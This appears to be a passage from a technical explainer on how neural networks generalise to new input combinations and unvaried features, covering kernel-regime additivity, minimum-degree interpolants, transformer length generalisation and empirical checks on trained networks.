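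For example, let $Y=e^{x_1+x_2+\eta}$, with doses $x_1$ and $x_2$ from 0 to 1 and noise $\eta$ uniform between −1 and 1. Suppose we know only that $Y$ is an increasing function of the sum of the doses and noise, and that the median noise is zero. The median response is 1 with no drug and 2.72 with a full dose of either drug. The largest response with no drug is also 2.72, so the largest noise has the same effect as a full dose. The largest response to a full dose of one drug is 7.39, which must then be the median response to full doses of both. An additive model of the medians would predict $2.72+2.72-1=4.44$.

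The paper proves that this kind of reasoning also works for a broader class of models, which can contain additive terms and several interaction terms. The interaction part must increase or decrease steadily with the noise. The neural networks that implement the method do not enforce all the assumptions, and single-drug data alone can't easily show whether the chosen number of interaction terms is adequate. The method still generalised to unseen combinations in tests on synthetic data, drug screens and the tuning of machine-learning models.

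### What the kernel regime predicts

None of this determines how an ordinary network will combine age and dose. *When Does Compositional Structure Yield Compositional Generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) gives an exact answer in the kernel regime for inputs made of separate parts, such as an age group and a dose. It assumes that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. This holds if each possible value of each part has its own input coordinate, which is 1 when the value is present and 0 otherwise. Infinitely wide networks with random weights preserve this property from layer to layer.

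With two parts, let the kernel be $\kappa_0$, $\kappa_1$ or $\kappa_2$ for inputs that share zero, one or both parts. We can write it as

$$K=\kappa_0+(\kappa_1-\kappa_0)\cdot(\text{number of shared parts})+(\kappa_2-2\kappa_1+\kappa_0)\cdot[\text{both shared}],$$

where the last bracket is 1 if the inputs share both parts and 0 otherwise. Kernel regression adds up these similarities over the training examples, each with its own coefficient. The first term contributes a constant, and the second contributes one value for each part. The third contributes something only if the exact combination was in the training data. On a new combination, the prediction is therefore $f_1(z_1)+f_2(z_2)$, a value for the first part plus a value for the second.

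The same argument works for any number of parts. The prediction is the sum of a value for each part and a value for each partial combination that appeared in training. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this conjunction-wise additivity. It limits the model's predictions only on new combinations. The model can still fit any labels on the training data, since each training combination can have its own correction.

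### Tasks that fit the rule, and tasks that don't

Adding two hidden values, such as the values of two symbols, clearly fits, and so does putting items in order. If a model learns that A ranks above B and B above C, it can compare A with C by subtracting C's learned rank from A's.

Context-dependent tasks also fit. Suppose an input has a context and two features, and the context determines which feature gives the answer. If the pair of features is new but each feature has appeared in each context, the model can use a value for each pairing of the context with a feature. The value for the relevant feature encodes the answer, and the value for the irrelevant feature is zero. If the context has never appeared with one of the features, the model has no value for that pairing and fails, even if another context with the same meaning has appeared with that feature.

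Judging whether two items belong to the same group is impossible in general. Suppose A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and none of the four pairs below was in the training data. A correct model needs a positive score for the matching pairs (A, C) and (D, F), and a negative score for (A, F) and (D, C). But when the score is a sum of a value for the first item and a value for the second,

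$$f(A,C)+f(D,F)=f(A,F)+f(D,C),$$

because both sides contain the same four values. The left side would have to be positive and the right side negative. So a kernel model can learn that A matches B and B matches C without being able to conclude reliably that A matches C. The logical operation "exactly one of the two" fails for the same reason, and multiplication of two hidden values doesn't fit the rule either.

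### How memorised corrections distort the sum

Even if a task fits the rule, kernel regression may predict the wrong values. Take the three kinds of patient again, with labels 0, 1 and 2 at $(0,0)$, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Suppose the kernel is 2, 1 or 0 when two inputs share two, one or no parts. This kernel has no term for the exact combination, so the model is additive and predicts 3 at $(1,1)$.

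Now change the kernel for two shared parts from 2 to 3. The equations for the coefficients are

$$\begin{pmatrix}3&1&1\\1&3&0\\1&0&3\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}\alpha_1\\\alpha_2\\\alpha_3\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\2\end{pmatrix},$$

with solution $\alpha_1=-\tfrac{9}{21}$, $\alpha_2=\tfrac{10}{21}$ and $\alpha_3=\tfrac{17}{21}$. The new input shares nothing with the first example and one part with each of the others, so the prediction is $\tfrac{10}{21}+\tfrac{17}{21}=\tfrac97$, or about 1.29.

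| Patient | Value for age | Value for dose | Memorised correction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, low dose | 8/21 | 1/21 | −9/21 | 0 |
| Old, low dose | 10/21 | 1/21 | 10/21 | 1 |
| Young, high dose | 8/21 | 17/21 | 17/21 | 2 |
| Old, high dose | 10/21 | 17/21 | none | 9/7 |

The model uses corrections because they keep the norm smaller, although it could have fitted the data without them. The new patient has no correction, so the output is too low. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. The two-layer ReLU kernel from earlier, without biases, also has this leak. With a separate input for each age group and dose, its kernel values are in the ratio 2 : 0.942 : 0.318, and its mean prediction at $(1,1)$ is 1.66.

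The size of the error depends on where zero is on the label scale. If we subtract the average label before training and add it back afterwards, the 3–1–0 kernel predicts 1.71 instead of 1.29. An additive model with a free constant predicts 3 either way.

For one family of addition tasks there is a simple formula. Define

$$S=\frac{\kappa_1-\kappa_0}{\kappa_2-\kappa_0},$$

which measures how strongly the model represents a single part. It is $\tfrac12$ for the purely additive kernel, $\tfrac13$ for the 3–1–0 kernel and 0.37 for the two-layer ReLU kernel. Suppose the parts have hidden values that average zero, such as the whole numbers from −4 to 4. Choose $p$ of these values, also averaging zero, and train on every pair that contains at least one of them. On all other pairs, the model returns the correct sum multiplied by

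$$m=\frac{pS}{1+(p-2)S}.$$

With $S=0.4$ and training pairs that all contain a zero, $p=1$ and $m=0.67$, so the model returns 4.67 for $3+4$. $m$ rises to 0.8 with two chosen values and to 0.89 with four. Choosing −4 and 4 gives the same result as choosing −1 and 1, because the kernel treats the symbols as unordered labels.

In this theory, depth worsens the memorization leak. Lippl and Stachenfeld prove that as the depth of a random ReLU network goes to infinity, its last-layer features come to represent only the full combination of inputs. A kernel model built on those features is then only a look-up table.

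### Shortcuts that fail on the new combinations

The second problem arises when some part of the input happens to predict most of the training labels. In the main experiment on context, each of the two features had six values, three for category 1 and three for category 2. The hardest version omitted all nine pairs in which the first feature indicated category 2 and the second indicated category 1, leaving 27 pairs in each context.

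Of these 27 pairs, 18 belong to category 1 in the context where the first feature decides, and 18 belong to category 2 in the other context. The context alone therefore predicts two thirds of the training labels, and the model can memorise the rest. But on the pairs left out, predicting from context always gives the wrong category. Each kernel model in the experiment got either all of these pairs right or all of them wrong, and on the hardest version most kinds of kernel got them wrong. The exceptions were kernels that represented pairs of parts strongly compared with single parts.

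Leaving out four pairs instead of nine reduced the shortcut's accuracy on the training data from 67% to 56%, and a much wider range of kernels then generalised correctly. A forecaster can calculate this accuracy before training. The more training labels a shortcut predicts correctly, and the more often it is wrong on the missing combinations, the less the forecaster should rely on the model learning the correct rule.

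The same problem occurs in a milder form with the three patients if the two young patients are labeled −1 and the old patient on a low dose is labeled 1, so that only age matters. The purely additive kernel predicts 1 for the old patient on a high dose. The 3–1–0 kernel predicts only 0.29, because in training the high dose occurred only with the label −1.

### Tests on image networks

Lippl and Stachenfeld tested these predictions on convolutional networks trained on pairs of MNIST digits, and on residual networks and vision transformers trained on pairs of CIFAR-10 photographs. Each image category stood for one symbol, so the networks had to recognise the images as well as combine them. The researchers could place the two images directly on top of each other or shift them apart.

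The networks' outputs on new combinations were close to the sum of a value for each part and a value for each partial combination seen in training. In the addition task, their average outputs were compressed towards zero by an amount roughly proportional to the correct answer, as the theory predicts. Moving the digits further apart or adding training pairs reduced this compression in the convolutional networks. Moving the images apart also helped the other two architectures, though much less for transformers. Neither of these two architectures fitted its training combinations perfectly.

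On the task with a context, all three architectures did better than chance in the two easier versions and worse than chance in the hardest. Scoring below chance is stronger evidence for the shortcut explanation than scoring at chance would be, because a network that had learned nothing useful would be right about half the time.

The formula for $m$ was less successful at predicting numerical values. In the convolutional networks, $S$ changed substantially during training, so they were not in the kernel regime. Networks with a higher starting $S$ generally showed less compression, but the values did not follow the formula. The theory also failed to predict errors for 1,800 image models trained to represent shape, size and position separately. Additive sums still described the average outputs of these models fairly well.

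### How feature learning changes the result

A network with small starting weights can generalize in ways that are impossible in the kernel regime. Lippl and Stachenfeld trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer of 1,000 units to match items. The networks with large starting weights learned the training pairs but failed on new ones. Those with starting weights about a million times smaller matched the new pairs correctly.

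They explain this by the tendency towards small total weight. A network can recognise the pairs (A, B) and (B, C) with separate units, but it needs less weight if one unit handles both. A unit that responds to any pair from the group also responds to (A, C), which was not in the training data. In the trained networks they examined, each unit had identical weights for items in the same group.

A convolutional network trained on the digit version also improved on new pairs, but only if the digits were far enough apart. When the digits were on top of each other, it did not generalise at all. So feature learning makes the correct answer on new pairs possible but does not guarantee it.

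Feature learning also changes the results on the addition task. In the kernel regime, outputs for new pairs show the same compression whether the values lie between the training values or beyond them. But ReLU networks that learned features added all the values between −4 and 4 perfectly after training on pairs containing −4 or 4. When trained on pairs containing −2 or 2, they added perfectly only between those values. The kernel formula would therefore predict errors between the training values that these networks don't make.

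### Linear and orthogonal representations

If a network's last hidden layer represents each combination as a sum of one vector per part, a linear output layer on top of it is an additive model, so it cannot memorise a correction for a single combination. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) prove in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* that a strong form of generalisation requires this additive structure. They study models that turn an image into a list of numbers, its embedding, and use a linear classifier to predict each concept, such as the object or its colour, from that embedding.

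A classifier may be required to identify every combination of concepts correctly after training on any permitted subset of combinations. Classifiers trained on different permitted subsets may also be required to assign exactly the same probabilities to every image. If both requirements hold, each concept has two values, and the classifiers are trained by gradient descent on cross-entropy, then each embedding must be a sum of vectors, one for the value of each concept. The direction in which the embedding moves when one concept changes must also be at right angles to the direction for any other concept.

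The permitted subsets can be very small. With $k$ concepts, $k+1$ combinations suffice if one is an anchor and each of the others differs from it in one concept. The three kinds of patient have this layout for $k=2$. Any model that meets the requirements must identify the fourth combination from the other three.

The word "requires" in the title depends heavily on the condition about equal probabilities, which Uselis and colleagues describe as an idealisation. A model that labelled every combination correctly, but with slightly different confidence after different training sets, would violate the condition. They found the structure only partly present in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, three widely used families of image models. Models with more of the structure did better on unseen combinations, so it is useful to measure before a forecast, though the comparison doesn't establish that the structure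 causes the improvement.

### A single linking fact

The data on young patients taking low doses determined the additive prediction because it connected two parts of the dataset. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (Rydel, 2026) studied the same effect in networks that learn relations between items. The model gives each item a position and each relation a displacement. It learns that relation $x$ leads from $a$ to $b$ by making $a$'s position plus $x$'s displacement equal $b$'s position. In the paper's artificial worlds, relation $z$ always leads to the same item as $x$ followed by $y$.

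Suppose the training facts say that $x$ leads from $a$ to $b$, $y$ from $b$ to $c$, and $z$ from $d$ to $e$. The network can fit all three with any displacement for $z$, because it can position $d$ and $e$ to match. Adding the fact that $z$ leads from $a$ to $c$ forces the displacement of $z$ to equal the sum of the other two. Under Rydel's general test, the training facts determine a law of this kind exactly when its equation is a weighted sum of their equations.

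In the experiment, one such fact was enough to make the other compositions learnable. Depth here is the number of matrices (one, two or three) that the networks multiplied to form their positions and displacements. The figures below are accuracies on held-out compositions 2,000 rounds of training after the change, averaged over 200 artificial worlds for each depth.

| Depth | With the linking fact | Without it |
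|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.4% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 100% | 3.2% |
| 3 | 100% | 2.6% |

Deeper networks learned faster. Half the networks had reached 90% accuracy after 1,850 rounds at depth 1, 160 at depth 2 and 60 at depth 3. In another experiment, where the data determined all 16 laws from the start, the slowest law at depth 1 typically took 5.4 times as long to learn as the fastest. If training stops early, a network may therefore get a combination wrong even though the data determine the answer.

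These networks have addition built in, and the laws in these worlds are additive, so the networks lack only a connecting example. A ReLU network also has to learn how to combine the parts. In the three-patient example, the data already included the connecting patients, but the wide ReLU network predicted 1.66 on average instead of 3.

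## Predicting the response to a feature that never varied in training

If every patient in a dataset received the same dose, the data do not show what a different dose would do. For inputs made of bits, a theory predicts how a trained network responds to changing a feature that never varied in training. For many networks, it predicts that the change makes almost no difference to the output.

### The minimum-degree interpolant

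Write each bit as +1 or −1. Any function of $d$ bits is then a sum of products of bits, called its Fourier expansion:

$$f(x)=\sum_{T}\hat f(T)\prod_{i\in T}x_i.$$

The sum runs over all $2^d$ sets $T$ of bits, and the product for the empty set is 1. The coefficient $\hat f(T)$ is the average over all inputs of $f(x)$ times the product of the bits in $T$. For example, the majority vote of three bits is $\tfrac12(x_1+x_2+x_3-x_1x_2x_3)$.

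A product's degree is the number of bits in it. A function's degree profile lists the sum of its squared coefficients at each degree, starting from the highest. For the majority vote of three bits, the profile is ¼, 0, ¾, 0. One profile is lower than another if it has the smaller entry at the first place where they differ. The minimum-degree interpolant is the function with the lowest profile among those that fit the training data. It is unique because if two different functions fit the data and had equal profiles, their average would also fit the data and would have a lower profile.

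Suppose the target is $x_1x_2$ and $x_1=1$ throughout training. The training outputs then equal $x_2$, and so

$$(1-\alpha)\,x_2+\alpha\,x_1x_2$$

fits them for every $\alpha$. The minimum-degree interpolant is $x_2$, with $\alpha=0$. It is wrong on every input with $x_1=-1$, where it returns $x_2$ instead of $-x_2$. For any target with one frozen bit, we get the minimum-degree interpolant by replacing that bit with its training value.

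We can also calculate the error if we know the target. In *Learning to Reason with Neural Networks*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2022) prove that half the average squared error over all inputs equals the frozen bit's influence. For a target that is always +1 or −1, the influence is the probability that flipping the bit changes the target, which is 1 for $x_1x_2$ and ½ for the majority vote.

### Why wide networks with random features select it

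*Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum* (Abbe, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies networks that see every input in one part of the input space and none in the rest. Its main theorem concerns random-feature models, networks with one hidden layer where only the output weights are trained. In these models, gradient descent from zero finds the fit with the smallest sum of squared output weights. If the target depends on a fixed number of bits, this fit approaches the minimum-degree interpolant as the number of hidden units, and then the number of input bits, goes to infinity.

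The frozen-bit example shows the idea of the proof. Let each unit compute $(1+b+w\cdot x)^2$, with the bias and every weight drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance $1/d$. The coefficient of $x_2$ in a unit is $2(1+b)w_2$, with mean square $4(d+1)/d^2$. The coefficient of $x_1x_2$ is $2w_1w_2$, with mean square $4/d^2$, which is $d+1$ times smaller. The network therefore needs larger output weights to produce $x_1x_2$ than to produce $x_2$.

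Coefficients of different products are uncorrelated across units, so with very many units their costs simply add. Each cost is the squared coefficient in the fit divided by the mean square above. The total is proportional to

$$\frac{(1-\alpha)^2}{d+1}+\alpha^2,$$

which is smallest at $\alpha=1/(d+2)$. At $x_1=-1$, the network returns $\tfrac{d}{d+2}\,x_2$. This is $0.5\,x_2$ if there are only two bits, $0.88\,x_2$ with 15 and $0.98\,x_2$ with 100. Extra bits that have nothing to do with the target therefore bring the fit closer to the minimum-degree interpolant.

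The theorem requires units that express products of every relevant degree strongly enough. ReLU units don't, because they express products of three, five or any larger odd number of bits unusually weakly. Abbe and colleagues trained a ReLU random-feature model on $x_0x_1x_2+x_0x_3x_4x_5$ with $x_0=1$. The trained model learned $x_1x_2$ in place of the first term, but split the second equally between $x_3x_4x_5$ and $x_0x_3x_4x_5$, and these halves cancel when $x_0=-1$.

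### Small starting weights have a similar effect

The second theorem concerns diagonal linear networks, which multiply each input by one weight per layer, then add up the results and a bias. Suppose the target is $x_1$ and $x_1=1$ in every training example, so the network only has to output 1. It can do this using the bias, the weights on $x_1$, or both.

With one layer, this is ordinary linear regression. The bias and the weight on $x_1$ receive the same updates, so training from zero gives $\tfrac12+\tfrac12x_1$, which is 0 at $x_1=-1$. With two or more layers, the update to each weight in the chain is multiplied by the other weights in it. If all of them start near zero, the bias fits the training value of 1 before the chain has changed much, so the network also returns about 1 at $x_1=-1$. Abbe and colleagues prove that shrinking the starting weights can make the coefficient of the frozen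 bit arbitrarily small. They prove a similar result for fully connected linear networks with two layers, under a condition on the starting weights, and conjecture it for deeper ones.

### Tests on transformers and other networks

*A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (Lintilhac and Shaikh, 2026) notes that the evidence for a minimum-degree bias in transformers, the architecture behind language models, consists of experiments and results on much simpler architectures.

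Abbe and colleagues trained transformers on three tasks with 15 bits, and every one learned a function very close to the minimum-degree interpolant. A network with four hidden layers and a two-layer network that learned features were less biased toward that interpolant and kept part of the higher-degree product. This part is the leakage, $\alpha$ in the formula above, and large learning rates can increase it.

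The bias can also disappear when the input has no irrelevant bits. When the target was $x_0x_1x_2x_3$, $x_0$ was frozen and the input contained only these four bits, a transformer almost recovered the true function. With a few irrelevant bits added, it learned the minimum-degree interpolant. The researchers explain a counterexample from *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) in the same way. In that paper, transformers trained on the logical AND of all the input bits learned a function other than the minimum-degree interpolant.

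Another exception is causal attention, where each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions, as in most language models. With 16 bits and no other information about position, the result depended on where the relevant bits were. For the target $x_0x_1$ with $x_0$ frozen, the leakage was 0.55, so the output at $x_0=-1$ was about $-0.1x_1$, close to neither candidate. Freezing $x_1$ instead produced almost no leakage. Adding position embeddings, which encode each bit's position, reduced the leakage with $x_0$ frozen from 0.55 to 0.17.

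Ma, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Making Transformers Logical*, tested a case in which both bits vary in training but are never both −1. The target is $x_0x_1$. The minimum-degree interpolant is $x_0+x_1-1$, the same additive rule as for the three kinds of patient. When both bits are −1, it returns −3, but the correct answer is 1. Ordinary transformers got the sign wrong on these inputs in all five runs.

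The errors Ma and colleagues report suggest that training did not converge to the minimum-degree interpolant, although they interpret this result as convergence. The average squared error over the test inputs was 1.41. If a quarter of those inputs had the missing combination, the typical output there was about −1.4, which corresponds to a leakage of 0.4. Only the sign, not the value, was predictable in this experiment.

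Ma and colleagues then added a trainable mask to the attention that favoured the interactions the target depends on, and accuracy on the missing combination rose to 100%. Setting the initial attention weights to produce the same pattern left accuracy at 0%, because training erased the pattern. The mask also helped on three other tasks, though on one it only reduced the error on unseen inputs from 15.0 to 5.4. Designing such a mask requires knowing which bits interact, as they acknowledge.

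### Inputs longer than those in training

If a short input is treated as a long one whose later bits are all 1, every bit beyond the training length is a frozen bit. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) use this in *Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* to show that a random-feature model fails on longer inputs whenever the target depends on any of the later bits. They also prove that no learning method can succeed for all targets.

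The architecture can supply information that the training data lacks. Chen and colleagues analyse a simplified form of attention that depends only on position. With absolute position embeddings, each position has its own parameters, and training on short inputs leaves the attention between two later positions at zero. With relative embeddings, the parameters depend on the distance between positions, so training on short inputs determines the attention between later positions at the same distances. The model then extends correctly to longer inputs if the target uses only distances that occurred in training.

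In practice, the data format can make generalization harder. When numbers of different lengths are written without padding, matching digits are not a fixed distance apart. Chen and colleagues designed an embedding that measures positions relative to markers such as the plus sign. A transformer with this embedding, trained on four-digit addition, was almost perfect on five-digit addition, while ordinary relative embeddings failed. They also note that adding a few long examples to the training data can help a lot, because the later positions then vary during training.

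Besides degree, another useful measure of simplicity here is program length. *What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* uses the length of the shortest program for a task in a small language that mimics a transformer's operations. Transformers extended counting and sorting, which have short programs, to longer inputs, but not parity (whether the number of 1s is odd or even). Writing out the running parity step by step makes each step simple, and most networks trained this way on lengths above 35 were perfect at length 50. There is no general rule for how long the training inputs must be. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (2026) proves that, for transformers in general, the required length can grow faster than any computable function.

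### Training on easy inputs first

Another version of the length problem fixes the number of bits and limits how many of them are −1 in training. If the target is $x_1x_2x_3$ and training inputs contain at most one −1, the minimum-degree interpolant is $x_1+x_2+x_3-2$. It returns −3 instead of 1 when two bits are −1, and −5 instead of −1 when all three are. Abbe and colleagues prove that when the target is a product of $k$ bits and training inputs contain at most $r$ bits equal to −1, the interpolant's average squared error exceeds $\binom{k-1}{r}^2$.

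The same bias can speed up learning when all kinds of input are available. Abbe and colleagues' Degree-Curriculum trains first on inputs with few −1s, then adds the others in stages. The first inputs give the network a low-degree function of the relevant bits, and later inputs only require it to raise the degree. A network trained this way learned the product of 30 bits, but the same network failed when trained on everything at once, even with 100,000 examples. The curriculum does not help with inputs that never appear in training.

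### Features with more than two values

The theory is less reliable for other kinds of input. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (Pushkin, Berthier and Abbe, 2024) gives an example where the target is always 1 and $x_1=1$ throughout training. The minimum-degree interpolant is the constant 1. But if the other inputs take three or more values, a random-feature model with units $(1+z)^2$ learns $\tfrac35+\tfrac25x_1$, which is 0.2 instead of 1 at $x_1=-1$.

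The difference comes from the squares $x_i^2$ that each unit contains. For ±1 bits, these all equal 1 and add to the constant. If the inputs take more than two values, the fit has to cancel the squares, which removes most of the constant that the units could supply. Producing the rest of the constant is then about as hard as using $x_1$. The coefficient of $x_1$ also depends on the type of unit. On normally distributed inputs, it was 0.43 with ReLU units and 0.007 with sigmoid units.

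Pushkin and colleagues also trained a transformer on $x_1x_2$, where each variable could be −1, 0 or 1, using only inputs in which at least one of the two was 1. At the higher of two learning rates, it learned a function close to a polynomial of degree four, although $x_1+x_2-1$ also fits the training data. On all nine possible inputs, that degree-four polynomial equals the smaller of the two numbers.

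| Unseen input | Target | Minimum-degree interpolant | Transformer, approximately |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| (−1, 0) | 0 | −2 | −1 |
| (−1, −1) | 1 | −3 | −1 |

A function can therefore be simple without having a low degree. The transformer did ignore the frozen input in another experiment, with a constant target and values from −2 to 2. For random-feature models, Pushkin and colleagues prove that the minimum-degree bias returns if the random weights are very small, or if the values are coded as evenly spaced points on a circle in the complex plane.

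### Forecasting the effect of a constant factor

A reasonable first prediction is that the network will respond as if the feature still had its training value. This prediction is most reliable when the inputs are ±1, many other bits vary, the starting weights are small and the learning rate is moderate.

This forecast can fail, depending on how the factor is coded. Suppose that linear regression, trained by gradient descent from zero, must learn to output 5 when one input, $x$, is always 10. The update to that input's weight is ten times the update to the bias, so training gives $0.05+0.495x$. If the input later changes to 0, the output falls from 5 to 0.05. If the training value is instead subtracted from the input beforehand, the input is 0 throughout training, and its weights receive no updates from the data, in a network of any depth. Like the third unit of the three-point network, they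 keep their random initial values unless weight decay removes them, so changing the factor can have an arbitrary effect.

If the feature should affect the output, it can help to combine it with one that varied. Suppose every patient in the training data took 10 mg tablets, but some took more tablets than others. A network that receives the number of tablets and their strength as separate inputs will probably treat two 20 mg tablets like two 10 mg tablets. If it receives the total dose in milligrams instead, it must treat them like four 10 mg tablets, which it may have seen in training.

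## Checking whether a theorem applies to a network actually trained

Few networks in use meet all the conditions of any theorem about extrapolation. They have finite width, learn features, and are usually trained on cross-entropy with an optimiser other than plain gradient descent. A theorem's prediction may still hold for such a network, and a forecaster can test this by measurement, given access to the weights and enough computing time to train several copies. Before measuring, the forecaster should write down the test inputs, the predicted outputs and the size of error that would count as a failure.

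The forecast also has to account for any preprocessing of the inputs. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) compares models that differ only in their preprocessing. They can have indistinguishable training losses and still diverge outside the training range, so you can't tell which forecast is right from a good score on inputs like the training data.

### Rays, seeds and widths

The first check measures the network's output along a few hundred rays, from the edge of the data to about ten times as far out. It fits a straight line to the output on the first fifth of each ray and measures the line's error at the end of the ray. This test is stricter than the $R^2$ measurements of Xu and colleagues, because a gently curved output could still have a high $R^2$.

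Another check for a ReLU network is to compare the fitted slope with the final slope, which is the network's output at $v$ with every bias set to zero. If they differ, there is at least one more bend at a larger $t$. In the earlier example with three units, the slope between $t=2$ and $t=6$ is 0 but the final slope is 1, so this check would have revealed the bend at $t=6$.

Every ReLU network's output eventually follows a straight line far from the data, so seeing one there is not evidence for the kernel regime. A line that starts soon after the data end is consistent with both Theorem 1 of Xu and colleagues and the results on smallest-weight fits. The slope can distinguish the two. For the four points on $x^2$, it is 5 under weight decay with a free linear term and 5.4 for the kernel regime's cubic spline. If a ReLU network's output levels off on every ray, the network probably has a normalisation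 layer between its input and output, and the straight-line forecasts don't apply.

One network is rarely enough to test a prediction about an average. In the example with two training points, the mean predictions of gradient descent and the Bayesian posterior at $(-1,0)$ differed by only 0.087, while single networks varied with a standard deviation of 0.96. Telling the two means apart at two standard errors would take almost 500 networks. If the networks are wide, initializing each one to output zero everywhere removes most of this variation.

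Variation between random starts persists at infinite width, so finding it in wide networks is not evidence against the kernel theory. The test should measure the gap between each trained network and the kernel prediction that includes that network's own starting function. By the bound of Lee, Xiao and colleagues, quadrupling the width should shrink this gap by roughly half or more. If the gap stays the same, the network is not approaching the kernel regime.

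### The kernel before and after training

The next check is to compute the network's tangent kernel at the training and test inputs, once with the starting weights and once with the trained weights, and run kernel regression with each kernel.

If the kernel at the start of training predicts the trained network's outputs outside the data, the kernel formulas apply, including those for slopes and for new combinations. If only the kernel from the trained network predicts them, the features changed and then settled, and the formulas can describe the network only after training. If neither kernel predicts them, the results on smallest-weight fits are the next to check, provided training used weight decay.

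Elmer and colleagues made this comparison in their study of the proton. The starting kernel's prediction was too low and missed the peak of the true curve. Switching to the kernel from after 100 rounds of training gave most of the improvement, and another 4,900 rounds changed the central prediction only slightly. However, each later prediction started from the network's own output at that stage, so some of the agreement came from the starting point. A cleaner test would start every kernel regression from zero.

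### Whole combinations and internal activations

A random split of the data can't test predictions about new combinations, because nearly every combination stays in the training set. The test has to remove whole combinations and retrain. Choose two values of one feature, A and D, and two of another, C and F, and remove all four pairs. Each value must still appear in training with other partners. Then compute

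$$f(A,C)+f(D,F)-f(A,F)-f(D,C)$$

from the average outputs over many random starts. Under the rule that Lippl and Stachenfeld proved for the kernel regime, the result is zero whatever the labels are. A clearly non-zero result means that the network has learned an interaction that a kernel model of this kind could not extend to new pairs. A result near zero supports the additive form, but the individual predictions can still be wrong because of memorisation leaks.

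The last measurement extends the earlier comparison of activation sizes to every layer. It must come before any normalisation, which would make all the lengths equal. If the activations shrink from layer to layer relative to those for training inputs, this fits the shrinking features that Kang and colleagues describe. If their size stays normal, the input may still be an unfamiliar combination.

### The path kernel

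Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, study a formula that needs no assumption about width. Domingos published it in 2020. As in the kernel regime, each small step of gradient descent changes the output at $x$ by a sum of similarities to the training inputs, but the similarity $K_t$ may now change during training. Adding up all the steps for $N$ examples gives

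$$f_T(x)=f_0(x)-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\int_0^T K_t(x,x_i)\,\ell'\big(f_t(x_i),y_i\big)\,dt,$$

where $\ell'$ is the derivative of the loss with respect to the output. Guo and colleagues extend the formula to training on random batches and to several common optimisers. Their version holds for the average output, up to an error proportional to the step size, and assumes smooth units. Because $K_t$ depends on the whole training run, the formula explains a trained network's output but can't forecast it.

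Each step of gradient descent moves the weights along a weighted sum of the gradients of the network's output at the training inputs. If the gradient at a new input is at right angles to all of these, the step has no direct effect on the output at that input.

Guo and colleagues trained six ReLU units on $y=2x+1$, using 100 inputs from 0 to 1.98. One unit switched on only above 2.0, so training never changed it, and the test error stayed higher than in a run where every unit initially switched at 1. They propose detecting such units by counting independent gradients. If adding the test inputs raises the count, the network's outputs on those inputs depend on parameter directions that training never adjusted.

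This count is not much use for large networks. When there are more weights than examples, almost any new input adds an independent gradient, even a perfectly ordinary one. A graded measure is more informative. The share of the new gradient's squared length that lies outside the training directions is

$$1-\frac{\Theta(x,X)\,\Theta^{-1}\,\Theta(X,x)}{\Theta(x,x)}.$$

For the wide network with training points $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, this share is 29% at $(1,1)$ and 97% at $(-1,0)$. The input $(10,0)$ is the farthest of the three from the data, but its share is zero because its gradient is ten times the gradient at $(1,0)$.

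Guo and colleagues also trained a network on handwritten digits from 0 to 4 and plotted its gradients in two dimensions. The digits 0 to 4 formed separate clusters, while 5 to 9 did not. This is weak evidence of a failure to extrapolate, because training included no labels for 5 to 9 and so did not teach the network to separate them.

A network trained on all ten handwritten digits then classified printed ones. It recognised 0 to 5 and 8 fairly well, but 6, 7 and 9 poorly. Accuracy was higher for printed digits whose gradients resembled those of the handwritten ones. This suggests that gradient similarity can help predict accuracy, although there were only ten printed images per digit. Images of the letters M, N, U, V and A had low gradient similarity to every digit.

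They also prove that the error left at the end of training lies almost entirely in directions that the final kernel can't change. They use this to explain extrapolation failures, but the theorem concerns error over the training distribution, so it doesn't bound the error elsewhere.

### Where trained networks leave the kernel regime

Whether a network is in the kernel regime depends on its output scale as well as its width. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), a review, reproduces an experiment in which a network of 200 ReLU units was trained to imitate a network of three. Two runs differed only in a constant multiplying the output. With a constant of 30, the loss fell while the weights hardly moved. With 0.1, the weights grew and clustered around the directions of the three target units. A large multiplier lets small weight changes fit the data, so the features can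 stay nearly fixed.

*Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) disputes the usual claim that networks in the kernel regime learn no features, and proposes a definition under which their features do evolve. For a forecast, this is mostly a question of terminology, because the formulas require a constant kernel under either definition.

Some infinite-width theories also cover networks that learn features. Huang and Deng describe results for gradient descent with added noise, where the per-unit gap between finite and infinite networks shrinks in proportion to one over the width. These results concern the distribution of the weights and don't provide a general formula for outputs outside the training data.

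Cross-entropy causes a different problem, because this loss approaches zero only if the scores grow without limit, which requires ever larger weights. Yu, Tian and Chen (2025), in *Divergence of Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel in Classification Problems*, prove that at any finite width the kernel eventually differs from its infinite-width value by at least $\lambda_0/(2n^2)$ for some pair of inputs, where $n$ is the number of examples and $\lambda_0$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the kernel matrix. This guaranteed change is tiny for large datasets: with 1,000 examples it is $\lambda_0/2{,}000{,}000$. But the change was easy to see when they trained a network of width 2,000 on six points for 10,000 rounds.

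Wide networks stay close to the kernel prediction early in cross-entropy training, so early stopping can make the theory more accurate. Any forecast of scores or slopes needs a stopping time, because both can keep growing as training continues. If training with squared loss stops early, the version of the kernel formula with partly fitted labels applies.

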